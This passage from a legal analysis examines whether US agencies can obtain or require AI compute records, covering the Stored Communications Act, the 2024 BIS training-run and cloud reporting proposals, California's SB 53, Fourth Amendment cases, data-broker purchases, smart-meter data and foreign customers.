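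The Act still covers some location data despite this exclusion. It protects non-content records that concern a customer of a covered service, even if the records didn't begin as electronic communications. For example, a cloud provider's note that a customer's job ran on certain machines in Ohio is a customer record, so an agency would normally need a section 2703(d) order to get it.

For a chip maker, the answer depends on what it does for the customer:

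- A company that only runs landmarks is probably outside the Act. Pings don't count as electronic communications, so carrying them doesn't make it an electronic communication service. It isn't storing or processing anything for the chip's owner either, so it is hardly a remote computing service. There is perhaps an 85% chance that a court would agree.
- Fleet Intelligence has a better chance of falling inside, because it processes readings for its customers. Its location records would then need a court order, like other customer records.

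Even if Fleet Intelligence's readings counted as content, the location signal would lose that status under the tracking-device exclusion if a court saw it as coming from such a device. A temperature reading in the same message might still count as content. NVIDIA's new role in government audits could end the content protection for customers altogether, because NVIDIA would then hold the data for more than storage or processing.

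If the Act doesn't cover the landmark operator, an agency can get the operator's logs with a subpoena, and the operator may hand them over without one unless a contract or another law forbids it. The wiretap law wouldn't stop agents from collecting the pings live, because it uses the same definition.

California police would face a stricter rule. CalECPA limits what they can get from a chip maker, and it also generally requires a warrant to obtain a device's location by communicating with the device itself. Pinging the researcher's workstation fits that description fairly closely. But the law doesn't bind federal agencies, which are the most likely to want to know where an AI chip has gone.

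## Can the government require reports on training runs?

Congress or a state legislature can probably require an AI developer to report the size of its own training runs. A federal agency probably can't make a cloud provider report its customers' runs unless Congress first changes the Stored Communications Act. No federal rule now requires either kind of report. The Commerce Department proposed requiring both in 2024, and the public comments on the cloud proposal set out many of the legal objections.

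### The Biden order and its two proposals

Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most capable models, and from cloud providers whose foreign customers were training large models. A president needs statutory authority to impose duties like these on private companies, and the order relied on a different statute for each group.

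The government used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to support national defence, to require reports from developers. The president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and inspect records when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Administering the Act includes studying whether American industry can meet defence needs. Officials must first define the purpose of an inquiry and check that no other agency already has adequate data. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

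BIS used this power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed to make the reports regular. Under the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), a company or person in the United States would have to notify BIS each quarter of plans for the next six months to do either of two things:

- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
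- acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast links between its machines

BIS would then send questions about the training, the security of the model weights, and the results of safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies at the time.

The start-up would have been far below both thresholds. Its 4,096 chips have a combined top speed of about 4.1 × 10^18 operations per second, or 4% of the cluster threshold. At the pace of its 60-day run, it would have needed about 706 days to reach 10^26 operations.

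It is debatable whether the Defense Production Act lets the government require these reports. BIS argued that weapons makers and cybersecurity firms would need advanced models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable. The Act's wording is broad enough to support a survey on those grounds, but permanent quarterly reports on safety tests look more like regulation of AI than a study of the defence industry. No company is known to have challenged the survey in court, so no judge has decided the question. The power is also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any new use would depend on a later extension.

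The cloud proposal came first, in January 2024, and relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind most US sanctions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a US cloud provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. If the Singapore company had trained such a model in Ohio, the provider's report would have included:

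- the company's name, address and ultimate owners
- its card, account or cryptocurrency wallet details
- the IP addresses it used, with the date and time of each access
- the estimated number of operations in the run, and its start and end dates
- the type of chip
- how the company protected its model weights, and any recent thefts

The proposal didn't say how large a model had to be. BIS planned to set the technical conditions later in interpretive rules. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting, cloud and data centre companies, objected that an agency can't create binding duties that way without asking for public comment. It also doubted that IEEPA lets the department regulate dealings entirely among Americans or the transmission of information.

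President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, and neither proposal became a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists the cloud proposal as not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the comment period closed in April 2024.

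A presidential order still supports the identity checks in the cloud proposal. On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose such checks on foreign cloud customers, and the 2025 revocation of Biden's order didn't cancel Trump's. BIS could therefore return to the identity checks without a new order, but the instruction to collect training-run reports came only from Biden's order.

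### What the law requires now

Developers' main duties now come from state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days.

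New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely.

Neither law requires a developer to state how many operations it used. The 10^26 threshold only determines who must comply. When a company publishes a framework because SB 53 requires one, it has in effect admitted passing 10^26 operations, but a reader can't tell whether it used slightly more than that or 50 times as much.

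In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a national version, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish frameworks much like California's and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

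The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that regulators could adjust, incident reports that state attorneys general could opt to receive, and independent auditors for the largest developers. In August, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session on the bill, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Neither the bill nor the draft is known to have become law.

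| Measure | Status | Does it call for a compute figure? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, only uses one as a threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No, only uses one as a threshold |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Not among the duties Restrepo lists |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Not among the duties Roll Call lists |
| White House review of new models | Executive order of June 2026 | No, taking part is voluntary |

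A developer can volunteer its own compute figures in a White House review, but the Stored Communications Act usually still bars a cloud provider from volunteering a customer's.

### Reports without suspicion

A reporting rule gives the government records about companies it has no reason to suspect. *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) is the leading case on whether the Fourth Amendment allows this. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 6–3, reasoning that the banks were parties to the transactions and that the Treasury had asked for limited information about a defined type of payment. The Court also upheld a separate duty to keep copies of cheques and other records, because the government would still need legal process to see them.

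A report on training runs above 10^26 operations would be similar. It would cover a defined event, contain a few facts and come from a company that took part. But two of the six justices in the *Shultz* majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, warned that a much broader reporting rule would raise serious constitutional problems.

Fixed thresholds also tend to cover more people over time. The cash threshold was still $10,000 half a century later, and banks filed about 20 million reports in 2023. A rule that covered at most 15 AI companies in 2024 would cover more as computing gets cheaper, unless regulators raised the threshold.

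*Patel*, the hotel register case, favours companies more. Hotels still had to keep registers, but they could object to a police demand to see them before being punished for refusing. In 2019 a federal trial judge applied that reasoning to regular reports in *Airbnb v. New York*. The city had ordered home-rental platforms to send it monthly data on every host, including names, addresses, nights booked and fees. The judge blocked the law because it demanded a large volume of customer records without suspicion and gave the platforms no way to contest a demand beforehand. The city later narrowed the law as part of a settlement.

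One can reconcile the two lines of cases by how much the government asked for, since the Treasury wanted reports of unusual transactions and New York wanted reports of all of them. On that view, a rule requiring cloud providers to submit every customer's usage logs each month would be legally vulnerable even if one customer's logs had no protection, because the provider has its own privacy interest in its business records.

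The 2024 developer proposal had features of both. It required a narrow quarterly notice but allowed follow-up questions that "may not be limited to" the listed topics. A developer threatened with prosecution for refusing to answer an unexpected question could have cited *Patel*.

Courts recently disagreed about a much larger reporting law. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required tens of millions of mostly small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama held that Congress had no power to pass it. A year later a judge in Michigan held that the law was an unreasonable search because it made companies hand over private information without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The Treasury exempted domestic companies that month. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama ruling. It held that Congress could pass the law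 under its power over commerce and that the reporting duty didn't violate the Fourth Amendment on its face.

A requirement to report training runs is easier to defend than that law, because it would cover the business activity of a few large companies rather than the home addresses of millions of owners. There is perhaps a 90% chance that a federal appeals court would uphold a statute requiring developers to report the number of operations in each run that exceeds 10^26 operations. The chance would fall to around 40% for a rule requiring providers to file every customer's minute-by-minute readings.

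### When a provider becomes the government's agent

A reporting rule raises a different Fourth Amendment problem if the provider has to examine customers' work to comply, because a court might then treat the provider as the government's agent.

Most of the relevant cases concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they find it, but not to look for it. Many platforms look anyway, by comparing the digital fingerprint of each file with those of known images. Defendants have argued that this makes the platforms government agents, and they have mostly lost. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name, the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not an agent because no law compelled the scanning. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement that it had an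 independent business purpose for scanning.

As Lu explains, appeals courts use different tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government, and any one of these is enough.

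Lu concludes that the 2024 cloud proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because they would have had to report only what they knew and would not have had to scan anything. Lu is probably right, but the question is closer than Lu suggests. The proposal covered transactions that "could" lead to the training of a large model, and its examples treated a "reason to believe" as enough. A wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned that a provider would have to investigate virtually any customer that bought computing power.

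Such pressure can matter even without a direct order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test certain workers for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government action, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made plain that it wanted the results. A cloud customer could make the same argument if its provider started inspecting training jobs only to avoid a penalty.

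But the provider's status matters only if it does something that would be a search if an official did it. Adding up chip-hours from its own meters is probably not a search, even if the government told the provider to do it. Reading a customer's code, training data or container logs to find out what a model is for probably is a search. Requiring providers to count computation is therefore much legally safer for the government than requiring them to find out its purpose.

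When a provider searches for its own reasons, officials may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go further than the provider did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email. An analyst at the national clearing house for such reports then opened the email and its other attachments. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote for the Tenth Circuit that this was a new search. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in 2021 for files that Google's system had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have disagreed, partly because they considered the matches so reliable that opening the file revealed almost nothing new.

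That reasoning would help the government less with AI training. A fingerprint match identifies a known file with near certainty, while automatically flagging a training run as dangerous involves guesswork. If officials opened the customer's data to check, they would learn much that the provider hadn't known. Lu points out that providers can reduce this risk by having employees review flagged runs, but the more review they do because it is expected under a law, the more they look like government agents.

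### Figures and opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a compulsory report is a form of speech. Courts are more lenient when the speech is commercial. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the government can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

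Lu uses this test to separate two kinds of content in a training-run report. The customer's name, the date of the run and the amount of computing are facts that the provider already records. Whether a model could be used maliciously is a judgement, and a provider that can't see the model has little basis for making it. A court might apply a much stricter test to a rule that required such a judgement.

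The *Zauderer* test may not apply to a report that only a regulator reads, since the case was about what customers see in advertisements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court held that these reports probably weren't commercial speech, because they required a company to give its views on contested political subjects, and so it applied the strictest test.

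SB 53 is therefore more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a rule that required only a number. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is an opinion on a disputed subject. California would answer that the law lets developers describe their own methods and reach their own conclusions. The state also defended the social media law as a transparency measure, and that wasn't enough. But it has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning how a website defines hate speech, and the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon is easier to test.

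Safety test results can include both facts, such as "The model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks", and conclusions, such as "The model poses a serious risk to national security". The 2024 developer proposal would have required test results and a description of safety measures, so much of it could probably have survived a legal challenge, though BIS could also have asked about any "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

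Lu's most ambitious First Amendment argument is that requiring providers to inspect encrypted training data would compel speech, because they would have to write software to get around their own protections. Lu reasons that courts have treated some code as expression and that the providers have publicly promised privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. The argument is uncertain because many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a task, and a decryption tool looks more like the second.

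Based on these distinctions, Lu recommends that legislators ask for objectively defined usage figures and transaction records, limit which companies must report, and use technology that proves compliance without revealing a customer's data. For example, a chip's built-in software could report only how much computing took place and where. Lu concedes that the figures that are easiest to collect may be poor indicators of danger.

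### Can an agency rule override the disclosure bar?

The most direct legal obstacle to the cloud proposal was the Stored Communications Act, which bans providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. The proposal would have required providers to do that, and BIS didn't explain how the requirement was consistent with the Act.

Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, described the conflict between the department's proposal and the Act six days before the comment period ended. Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and information security work, and Litt had been the top lawyer at ODNI. They noted that the proposal defined a cloud provider in almost the same words as the Act defines a remote computing service. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute, so the department needed another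 statute that could. They argued that IEEPA was not enough, because its general terms date from 1977 and the Act's specific ban came later, in 1986. Congress could have written an exception for national emergencies into the Act but didn't.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, agreed that compliance would force providers to violate the Act. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* said that the rule directly conflicted with the Act. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), several trade associations asked the government to clarify whether and how the rule interacted with the Act.

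BIS could have replied that a reporting rule is itself a kind of legal process, since the Act lets agencies use a subpoena that a federal statute authorises, and IEEPA lets officials demand reports. But a subpoena covers specified records in a particular inquiry, whereas this rule would have required every provider to report future customers that no one was investigating. Even if a court treated the rule as a subpoena, it would reach only basic details such as names and payment methods, not the estimated number of operations.

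The law on child abuse material also suggests that a duty to report does not automatically override the Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure. When Congress required platforms to report this material, it added an exception to the Act that lets them send the reports. It would hardly have needed the exception if the duty alone were enough. There is perhaps an 85% chance that a court would have struck down the cloud reporting duty for providers the Act covers.

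SIIA also objected to the duty to log customers' IP addresses. It argued that continuous logging would amount to using a pen register, a device that records who is communicating with whom. Using one generally requires a court order. This objection is weaker because the pen register law has exceptions for a provider's own billing and operations, and many providers already log addresses for those purposes. The objection would be stronger for a provider that started logging only because of the rule.

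An agency could still get much of what it wanted without changing the Act:

- It could require providers to keep records. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the proposal's record-keeping duty was lawful under the Act, though bad for privacy. Providers would have kept foreign customers' details for two years after an account closed, and BIS could have subpoenaed the basic ones.
- It could limit the reporting duty to companies outside the Act, such as some landlords. They usually know much less about what their tenants run.
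- It could make providers ask customers for consent, which is one of the Act's exceptions. A court might not accept consent that a rule effectively forced on every customer.
- It could require the customer to report.

### Developer or provider?

The last option avoids the Stored Communications Act and produces a better report in most cases:

| | Developer's report | Cloud provider's report |
|---|---|---|
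| Operations used | Can count the whole run | Can estimate only the part on its own chips |
| Purpose and safety tests | Knows both | Usually knows neither |
| Risk of false figures | May understate a run to stay below a threshold | Has less reason to, and the billed hours are hard to fake |
| Stored Communications Act | Doesn't apply to its own records | Blocks the report if the provider is covered |
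| Foreign developers | Hard to enforce against a company abroad | Covers any run on a US provider's chips |

SIIA said that a provider normally sees only how much capacity a customer uses and on what type of machine. The trade associations likewise said in their letter that providers don't have ready access to customers' training or security practices, although the cloud proposal would have required providers to report on both. A provider could have asked the customer, but the accuracy of its report would then have depended on the customer's answer.

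If a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, half on one provider's chips and half on another's, each provider sees only 6 × 10^25. Neither provider would report the run under a 10^26 threshold, but the developer knows the total and would have to report it.

The developer has an incentive to understate its compute use. A law could deal with this by making developers attach their cloud bills. Officials could then compare the start-up's reported figure with the most its chips could have done in the billed hours, about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A report of 8.5 × 10^24 would imply 40% utilisation, which is believable. A report of 10^24 would imply under 5%, and officials would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud bill, so officials would need its purchase or power records instead.

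A bill check works less well for a developer abroad. The Singapore company could ignore a US reporting rule unless its access to American chips depended on compliance, which helps explain why the Biden order put the duty on providers. But SIIA warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the identity checks but recommended that BIS delay the AI reporting rules until it had convinced allies to adopt complementary ones. If Congress wanted reports on foreign customers anyway, it could add an exception to the Stored Communications Act for a short list of facts, such as the customer's name, the chip-hours and the dates.

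## Which records fall outside these protections?

Compute usage records get most of their protection from the Stored Communications Act, which restricts only certain companies. An agency can avoid the Act by going to a company it doesn't cover, or by buying a record from another private party that has already obtained it. The Fourth Amendment fills few of these gaps because it probably doesn't protect most usage logs. It protects foreign customers abroad even less.

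### Buying what an agency can't demand

A cloud provider can't sell a customer's usage logs to an agency, but it can sell them to a private company that resells them to the agency. The Brennan Center calls such data "laundered through a middleman", according to Resch's Criminal Legal News article *Surveillance for Sale*.

Records may also reach an agency through a company the customer shares them with. Suppose the start-up lets a software firm read its itemised cloud bill to look for savings. The firm may be a remote computing service, since it processes customers' data over a network, and the Act would then stop it from selling the bill to an agency. But if its contract lets it sell the data to a market research company, that company could probably resell the data to anyone, including an agency.

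No agency has publicly acknowledged buying AI customers' usage logs. But the National Security Agency (NSA) confirmed in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden that it buys similar records, called netflow data, including data on communications entirely within the United States. These records show which internet addresses exchanged data, when, and how much. They might reveal a huge upload to the start-up's cluster just before its run, or the steady traffic of a finished model answering users. They wouldn't show the messages between chips inside the building.

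The FBI told the Senate in March that it still buys location data (Techdirt, *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data*, 2026). In September, ODNI published its first report on the commercial data that intelligence agencies buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require federal law enforcement to publish such reports too.

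Agencies argue that *Carpenter* limits what the government can force a company to disclose, not what it can buy. They could cite *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), in which an undercover officer bought magazines from an adult bookshop. The Supreme Court held that the purchase was neither a search nor a seizure.

But the bookshop was selling its own magazines, while a data broker sells information about other people, usually without their knowledge. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology compared government purchases of this information to police paying a landlord for a spare key to someone's home. Gorsuch's property approach leads to a similar objection, since a valet who may park a car has no right to sell it.

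*Chatrie* concerned a demand to Google, and the Supreme Court majority's wording helps both sides of the dispute over whether police intrude on privacy by buying location records. The majority writes in its introduction that police intrude when they "demand" the records, but in its conclusion that they do so when they "access" them, which a buyer also does. Resch found no court that had squarely decided the question, and thinks the government's distinction between buying and demanding records is harder to defend after *Chatrie*. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, also suggests that the ruling could limit access through brokers. ZwillGen expects disputes over customers' consent to continue, especially where companies want to make money from location data.

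There is perhaps a 55% chance that a federal appeals court would require the government to get a warrant before buying someone's phone location history. The chance is under 10% for the start-up's minute-by-minute logs, because the court would first have to decide that the Fourth Amendment protects them.

Courts may rarely get to review the government's purchases of data. Resch reports a warning in the terms of Locate X, a commercial phone-tracking tool, that its data may be unsuitable for legal proceedings. An agent can use purchased data to find a suspect, then build the case from other evidence. The defendant may never learn about the purchase and so be unable to challenge it.

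The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying the kinds of customer records that the Stored Communications Act covers, a description that fits cloud usage logs well. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework*, from The Regulatory Review, cites the House vote as evidence that limits on government access to data are politically viable.

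Two proposals from 2026 look less useful to the start-up:

- Wyden's office published the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which reuses the older bill's name for one of its parts. The heading of its main section mentions only "personal data" and federal law enforcement. A company's chip-hours may not count as personal.
- Representative Warren Davidson proposed an amendment to stop intelligence agencies from buying location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, according to the Office of Rep. Davidson's *Davidson Introduces Amendment to FISA Reauthorization to Protect Americans’ Data*. It was about phones, not chip-hours.

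Congress enacted neither. The Biden White House opposed the 2024 bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could have kept buying data that US agencies could not. That objection is reasonable for phone locations, which brokers already sell widely, but weaker for AI usage logs, because they have no known market yet and a ban could discourage one from forming.

### Companies that can simply hand records over

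A chip maker's sales list, a landlord's power readings and a server maker's repair records usually fall outside the Stored Communications Act, so these companies can give them to an agency without a subpoena. This is fairly certain for sales and repair records, but less certain for the records of a monitoring service such as Fleet Intelligence, which may be a remote computing service under the Act.

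The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally restrict private companies. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private parties took a man's papers from his office and gave them to federal officials. The Supreme Court held that the government could keep them because it had played no part in taking them. The Amendment could apply if officials pressured a company into searching its customers' data. A chip maker that needs export licences may find an official request hard to refuse, but a court would probably want stronger evidence of pressure than that.

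The start-up might therefore depend on contracts it didn't sign. Its provider's lease may require the landlord to keep power readings confidential, but the start-up isn't a party to the lease and would probably struggle to enforce it. Trade secret law is also limited, because federal law protects people from trade secret claims when they report a suspected violation to an official in confidence. That would protect an engineer at a server maker who reported a repair request from Shenzhen for a machine the company had sold to a buyer in Ohio.

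The 2024 House bill would have partly closed this gap by extending the ban on voluntary disclosure to companies that store or process communications for a covered provider. The extended ban might have covered a cloud data centre's landlord, but not a chip maker's sales department.

The government has a good argument for leaving some records unprotected, because export enforcement depends on tips. A supplier is often the only company that can see that a serial number has turned up in the wrong country. A narrower reform could protect tips about a suspected crime while banning the routine transfer of every customer's records.

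### A warrant for data held by third parties

The most ambitious proposal is the Surveillance Accountability Act, H.R. 8470, which Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced on 23 April 2026. According to the text on Bill Sponsor's *Surveillance Accountability Act* (2026) page, the bill would bar the government from accessing "any data, metadata, or personal information held by a third party" without a warrant, "regardless of whether the third party consents or cooperates". It names cloud storage companies and data brokers as examples of third parties.

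The bill would cover records that the government buys or that companies hand over voluntarily, as well as those it subpoenas, and it isn't limited to personal data or to particular kinds of company. The government would need a warrant for the start-up's invoice, its usage logs and NVIDIA's record of who bought its chips. A customer could waive this protection in a contract only if the waiver was "knowing, voluntary, and explicit", so a general clause about lawful requests probably wouldn't be enough. The government could still use public information, act in an emergency or rely on consent without a warrant.

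Massie argues in *Representatives Massie, Boebert Introduce Surveillance Accountability Act* (Office of Rep. Boebert) that the warrant rule should be the same whether information is on a phone, in the cloud or with another company. That rule would in effect abolish the third-party doctrine by statute, including for bank records like those in *Miller*.

Such a broad rule would deprive grand juries and civil regulators of many of the records they now subpoena, since they often can't get warrants. Read literally, the bill would also stop an export official from reading the server engineer's tip, because the repair record is data held by a third party. The drafters may not have intended this, but the listed exceptions don't clearly cover a supplier that volunteers information about a customer.

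The bill would let people sue federal employees for violating their Fourth Amendment rights, but it doesn't expressly let them sue for violations of the new statute. If an agent took the start-up's usage logs without the required warrant, the start-up might still lose its lawsuit, because a court could hold that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect those logs. The bill also doesn't expressly exclude evidence obtained this way from trial.

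The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely.

### What the electricity meter shows

An agency can learn about a data centre's computing from its electricity use. Assume that each of the start-up's 4,096 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

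4,096 × 1.4 kW ≈ 5,700 kW, or 5.7 megawatts

That is as much as nearly 5,000 average American homes use. A meter that took a reading every 15 minutes would produce 5,760 in 60 days, compared with 354 million for each metric in the provider's log. Those few readings could still show when a large run began, whether it stopped and roughly how many chips were working. They would be much less useful if one meter served several tenants.

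The Stored Communications Act doesn't cover electricity supply. The most helpful precedent for customers is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The city-owned utility in Naperville, Illinois, replaced residents' meters with ones that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and kept the data for up to three years. When a residents' group sued, the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, because it could show when people were home and what appliances they were using.

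The court rejected the city's reliance on the third-party doctrine because the city collected the data itself, with no third party involved, and because people don't agree to constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity.

The residents still lost, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility wanted the data to run a modern grid, not to find evidence of crimes. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easy access to them.

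A commercial data centre has a weaker claim than the residents in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), because the court there relied on *Kyllo* and the special privacy of the home. Many data centres also buy electricity from private companies, so the government can invoke the third-party doctrine. Courts have accepted that argument even for household power records. In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his home's power records. A year later, in *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association*, the Ninth Circuit enforced an administrative subpoena for the records of three Alaskan homes.

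*Naperville* could matter more when the utility is public. In Memphis, for example, xAI's first large data centre gets power through a city-owned utility that buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. If officials used such a utility's readings to look for illegal training runs, they couldn't rely on *Naperville*'s finding that the search was reasonable, because their purpose would be enforcement. But the data centre would first have to persuade a court that reading its meter was a search, and it has perhaps a 10% chance of doing so.

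State law can give stronger protection. Sacramento's public utility spent years searching customers' electricity readings for signs of cannabis growing and sent the police more than 33,000 tips about households with high usage. In November 2025 a California judge held that this violated a state law on the disclosure of electricity data.

Procedural rules can also stop a federal agency from collecting records. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use, relying on an emergency exception to skip the usual public comment. Miners sued, and a judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. The agency then abandoned it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. It could have tried again with public comment, so the case protects companies only from surveys that skip that step.

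H.R. 8470 would require a warrant for a private utility's readings. It probably wouldn't apply to readings that a public utility took itself, because no third party holds them. Governments have a strong reason to keep some access, since a large data centre can strain the local grid. That justifies giving figures to grid planners, but not giving them to the police without a judge's approval.

Even under a complete ban on sharing meter data, an agency could estimate the power capacity of large data centres from satellite images and building permits, as the research group Epoch AI already does.

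### Reports already filed

Once a company has filed a report, the law mostly controls who else may see it. Several federal statutes keep business information from the public, but they do much less to stop officials from sharing it with one another:

| Law | Can the public see it? | Can other agencies? | Can Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Not licence or investigation records, unless the Commerce Secretary finds release to be in the national interest | Yes, with some limits | Yes, if the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee asks |
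| Defense Production Act | Not if the company asked for confidentiality, unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence | The clause doesn't say | The clause doesn't say |
| Trade Secrets Act | Only if another law authorises disclosure | The same | The same |
| Freedom of Information Act's exemption for business secrets | The agency may refuse | Doesn't apply | The exemption gives no ground to refuse |

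The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal business secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. But in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under this Act. The company has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act instead, and that option may not be available for export records.

If a newspaper asks for a training-run report, the agency can probably refuse. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The Supreme Court dropped the lower courts' requirement that companies show disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

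The start-up's chip-hours would meet that test if the agency had promised confidentiality. A developer that had already published the size of its training run couldn't claim the figure was secret, though it might still protect the run's dates and the names of its cloud providers.

Records are harder to keep from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a company tried to stop the FTC from giving a House subcommittee its estimates of natural gas reserves. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the disclosure, and courts generally presume that committees will handle such material responsibly. The export statute forbids committees to publish confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. But the Constitution would protect a member from being sued for reading a figure aloud in a debate.

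Companies may worry more about agencies sharing their reports with each other. A developer could file a report for a study of the defence industry, and the FBI might later use it in a criminal case. The Fourth Amendment would rarely prevent this, because passing on information that the government already holds lawfully isn't usually a new search. California's SB 53 also lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government, although it exempts those reports from the state's public records law.

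H.R. 8470 wouldn't help, because the government would already have the report. Lu's proposal to collect only a few objective facts would reduce the harm, but it wouldn't restrict how agencies used those facts.

A stricter rule could follow census law, which bars the Census Bureau from using a company's answers for anything but statistics or passing them to another agency for enforcement. In *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the FTC could still demand the copy a company kept in its own files. Congress protected those copies the following year. It could do the same for training-run reports, which would give developers less reason to fear answering honestly.

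The government argues that separate agencies often hold parts of the same case. The Bureau of Industry and Security may have a report that a cluster exists, while customs officials know that some of its chips never arrived. A census-style ban on sharing records would keep the agencies from combining this information. A compromise would allow sharing for export enforcement and serious safety threats but require a court order for other uses.

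### Foreign customers and chips abroad

A Singapore company that rents chips in Ohio probably has no Fourth Amendment rights in its usage logs, however revealing they are. The main case is *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990). US drug agents, working with Mexican police, searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico while he was in custody in California. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply to the search. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the amendment protects "the people", meaning those who belong to the national community or have developed a sufficient connection with the country.

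Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the Court's opinion but wrote that he wouldn't give much weight to the words "the people". He relied more on how impractical it would be to require US warrants for searches abroad. That concern hardly applies to the Singapore company's logs, since a judge in Ohio could easily issue a warrant for a data centre there. The company could also argue that a large contract with an American provider gives it a connection to the United States.

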